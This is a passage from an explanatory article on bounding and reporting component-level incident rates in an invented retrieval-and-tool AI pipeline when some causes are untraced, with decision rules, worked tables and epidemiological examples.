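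The bounds would prevent this mistake. Suppose the better logs also rule out the retriever in eight incidents that would previously have been masked. Its range is then 14 to 28 incidents, compared with 6 to 36 before. The change between the periods could be from a fall of 22 to a rise of 22, so the reports provide no evidence of a trend.

Slavova and colleagues describe this happening in South Carolina, where the reported death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. The state had begun collecting the names of specific drugs for all deaths, and the share of drug-poisoning certificates that listed them rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. Dividing each year's rate by that share gives 8.1 and 9.9, so most of the apparent doubling disappears. This rough correction assumes that opioids were equally common among deaths with and without a named drug.

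A change in recording can also coincide with a real change. When some American states added a pregnancy checkbox to death certificates, their measured maternal mortality rose from 9 to 22 per 100,000 live births, according to *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*. The checkbox picked up deaths that the old certificates had missed and added false positives. But *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* found that rates for all groups kept rising from 2018 to 2019, after every state had adopted the checkbox, so the checkbox does not explain the whole increase.

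For a fair comparison, the operator can review the new incidents twice, once with all the evidence and once with only the records the old logs would have kept. If the restricted review traces about six incidents to the retriever, the apparent rise came from better logging. Slavova and colleagues warn that slow improvements in tracing are harder to spot than sudden ones, so the operator should plot the share of masked incidents beside every component's rate.

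### When the range does not settle the matter

Suppose a new retriever costs $22,000 and would prevent all the incidents the old one causes, each of which costs $1,000. The team knows only that the old retriever caused between 6 and 36 incidents in the last 200,000 requests, and it would cause the same number in the next 200,000. Before deciding, the team can investigate the 30 masked incidents that the retriever may have caused, at $200 each.

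| Option | Cost with 6 retriever incidents | Cost with 36 | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old retriever | $6,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $14,000 |
| Buy the new one | $22,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 | $16,000 |
| Investigate, then choose | $12,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $6,000 |

The *worst-case rule* is to choose the option with the lowest maximum cost, which here is buying the new retriever. This rule suits a team that could not survive a very bad outcome. But it can waste money, since the team would spend $22,000 on a problem that may cost only $6,000.

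An option's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best option given the true number. The maximum regret is $14,000 for keeping the old retriever and $16,000 for buying the new one. The *minimax-regret rule* picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, so if the team could not investigate, it would keep the old retriever.

If the team can investigate, the minimax-regret rule favours doing so, because the only regret is the $6,000 fee. This holds as long as the fee is below $14,000, or about $467 per incident. Under the worst-case rule, the team would never pay for an investigation here, because that rule is based only on the case with 36 retriever incidents, where investigating would just confirm that the team should buy the new retriever.

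The team can investigate the incidents in stages. Investigating 15 of these 30 as part of the sample cost $3,000 and narrowed the range to between 15 and 30. Keeping the old retriever could now cost at most $8,000 more than buying the new one, and buying the new one at most $7,000 more than keeping the old one. Investigating the other 15 would cost another $3,000, so it is still worthwhile by this rule.

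A manager who is willing to assign probabilities can minimise the expected cost instead. If every number from 6 to 36 is equally likely, the average is 21 and the manager should keep the old retriever, though its expected cost is only $1,000 lower. Using the symmetric estimate of 12.8, keeping it is cheaper by about $9,000, while using the sample's estimate of 24, buying the new one is cheaper by $2,000. Manski considers expected cost, the worst case and minimax regret all reasonable criteria, but notes that a manager cannot use any of them to show that a choice is optimal while the truth remains uncertain.

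These rules also apply to the choice of which component to repair first. If the benefits of options A and B lie between L and U, with a subscript for each option, the minimax-regret rule picks A when

U_B − L_A < U_A − L_B.

With the original bounds, starting with the model could prevent at most 24 fewer incidents than starting with the retriever. The maximum shortfall from starting with the retriever instead is 44, so the rule selects the model. The worst-case rule gives the same choice, because the model's lower bound of 12 is higher than the retriever's 6.

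Manski points out that a planner who can divide resources may do better by doing so. Under the formula, 24/(24 + 44), or 35%, of the effort here would go to the retriever and the rest to the model, reducing the largest regret from 24 incidents to about 15.5. This works only if part of a repair brings a proportionate part of the benefit, but spending 35% of the time needed to fix a software bug may achieve nothing.

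All these calculations treat the bounds as exact. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews minimax-regret rules that also allow for chance variation in the data, which matters most when there are few incidents.

Investigating existing incidents can reduce uncertainty about a component's incident rate more than waiting for new ones. *More data or better data* (Dominitz and Manski, 2018) studied a similar choice in surveys, between interviewing more people and getting answers from more of those already selected. It found that better data can be the better use of money long before a sample reaches the thousands. In the invented pipeline, an estimate based on 15 investigated incidents has a slightly lower upper confidence limit for the retriever than the bounds would have after ten times as much traffic.

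### What to report

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the bounds and to replace the analyst's assumption with another. This is a completed report for the invented pipeline:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | All reviewer-confirmed wrong or missing answers caused by one fault, counted once |
| Responsible component | The one whose correction makes the rerun succeed |
| Exposure | 200,000 requests, all of which used all three components |
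| Total incidents | 60, or 30 per 100,000 requests (95% interval 23 to 39) |
| Candidate sets at first review | Retriever 6; model 12; tool caller 4; retriever or model 14; model or tool caller 8; any of the three 16 |
| Investigations | A random half of each masked group, 19 in total, all resolved |
| Share masked | 63% at first review, 32% after the investigations |
| Assumption behind the estimates | Within each masked group, the investigated incidents are typical of the others |

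The component rates follow in a separate table, per 100,000 requests:

| Component | Estimate | 95% interval for the estimate | Bounds | 95% interval for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 12 | 7.6 to 19 | 7.5 to 15 | 4.2 to 21.4 |
| Language model | 14 | 9.1 to 21.5 | 10 to 19.5 | 6.1 to 26.7 |
| Tool caller | 4 | 1.7 to 9.3 | 3 to 9 | 1.1 to 14.2 |

The report should also list what the investigators found in each masked group, along with the dates and component versions. If the analyst used an automated judge to assign causes, the report should name the judge and give its error rate for each component.

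Leaving out the counts by candidate set can change a decision. Suppose the operator had published only that reviewers traced 6 of the 60 incidents to the retriever and could not trace 38. A reader would have to assume that the retriever might have caused all 38, for a total of 44, or 22 per 100,000 requests, which is above the supplier's limit of 20. The counts by candidate set rule out the retriever for eight of the 38, which lowers the upper bound to 18 per 100,000.

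If a summary has room for only one sentence, the analyst can still include both the estimate and the range. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where one participant suggested writing the average first and then the range in brackets. For the retriever, the analyst could write, "About 12 incidents per 100,000 requests (between 7.5 and 15, depending on what caused the incidents we have not traced)." The full report can then give the assumption behind the estimate and the allowance for chance.

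### Signs of hidden masking

Many published component rates come without this information. Several signs suggest that masking has affected a rate:

- The component rates add up to less than the system rate. The publisher has probably counted only identified incidents, so each rate is really a lower bound. For the invented pipeline's first review, such rates would be 3, 6 and 2, which account for only 11 of the 30 incidents per 100,000 requests.
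- The component rates add up exactly to the system rate, but the publisher does not mention any untraced incidents. Someone may have divided them among the components using an assumption that the report leaves out.
- The percentages refer only to incidents with a known cause. Paul and Nandy's shares are of this kind, although they state the restriction openly.
- The publisher gives a confidence interval but no share masked. The interval may be narrow only because the calculation treats doubtful causes as certain.
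- One component's rate changes sharply while the system rate stays level, around the time of a change in logging, staff or automated judge.

A reader who finds one of these signs can ask the publisher how many incidents were untraced. If the publisher provides that number, the exposure, and the number of incidents traced to the component, the reader can calculate rough bounds by attributing none of the untraced incidents to the component for the lower bound and all of them for the upper bound.
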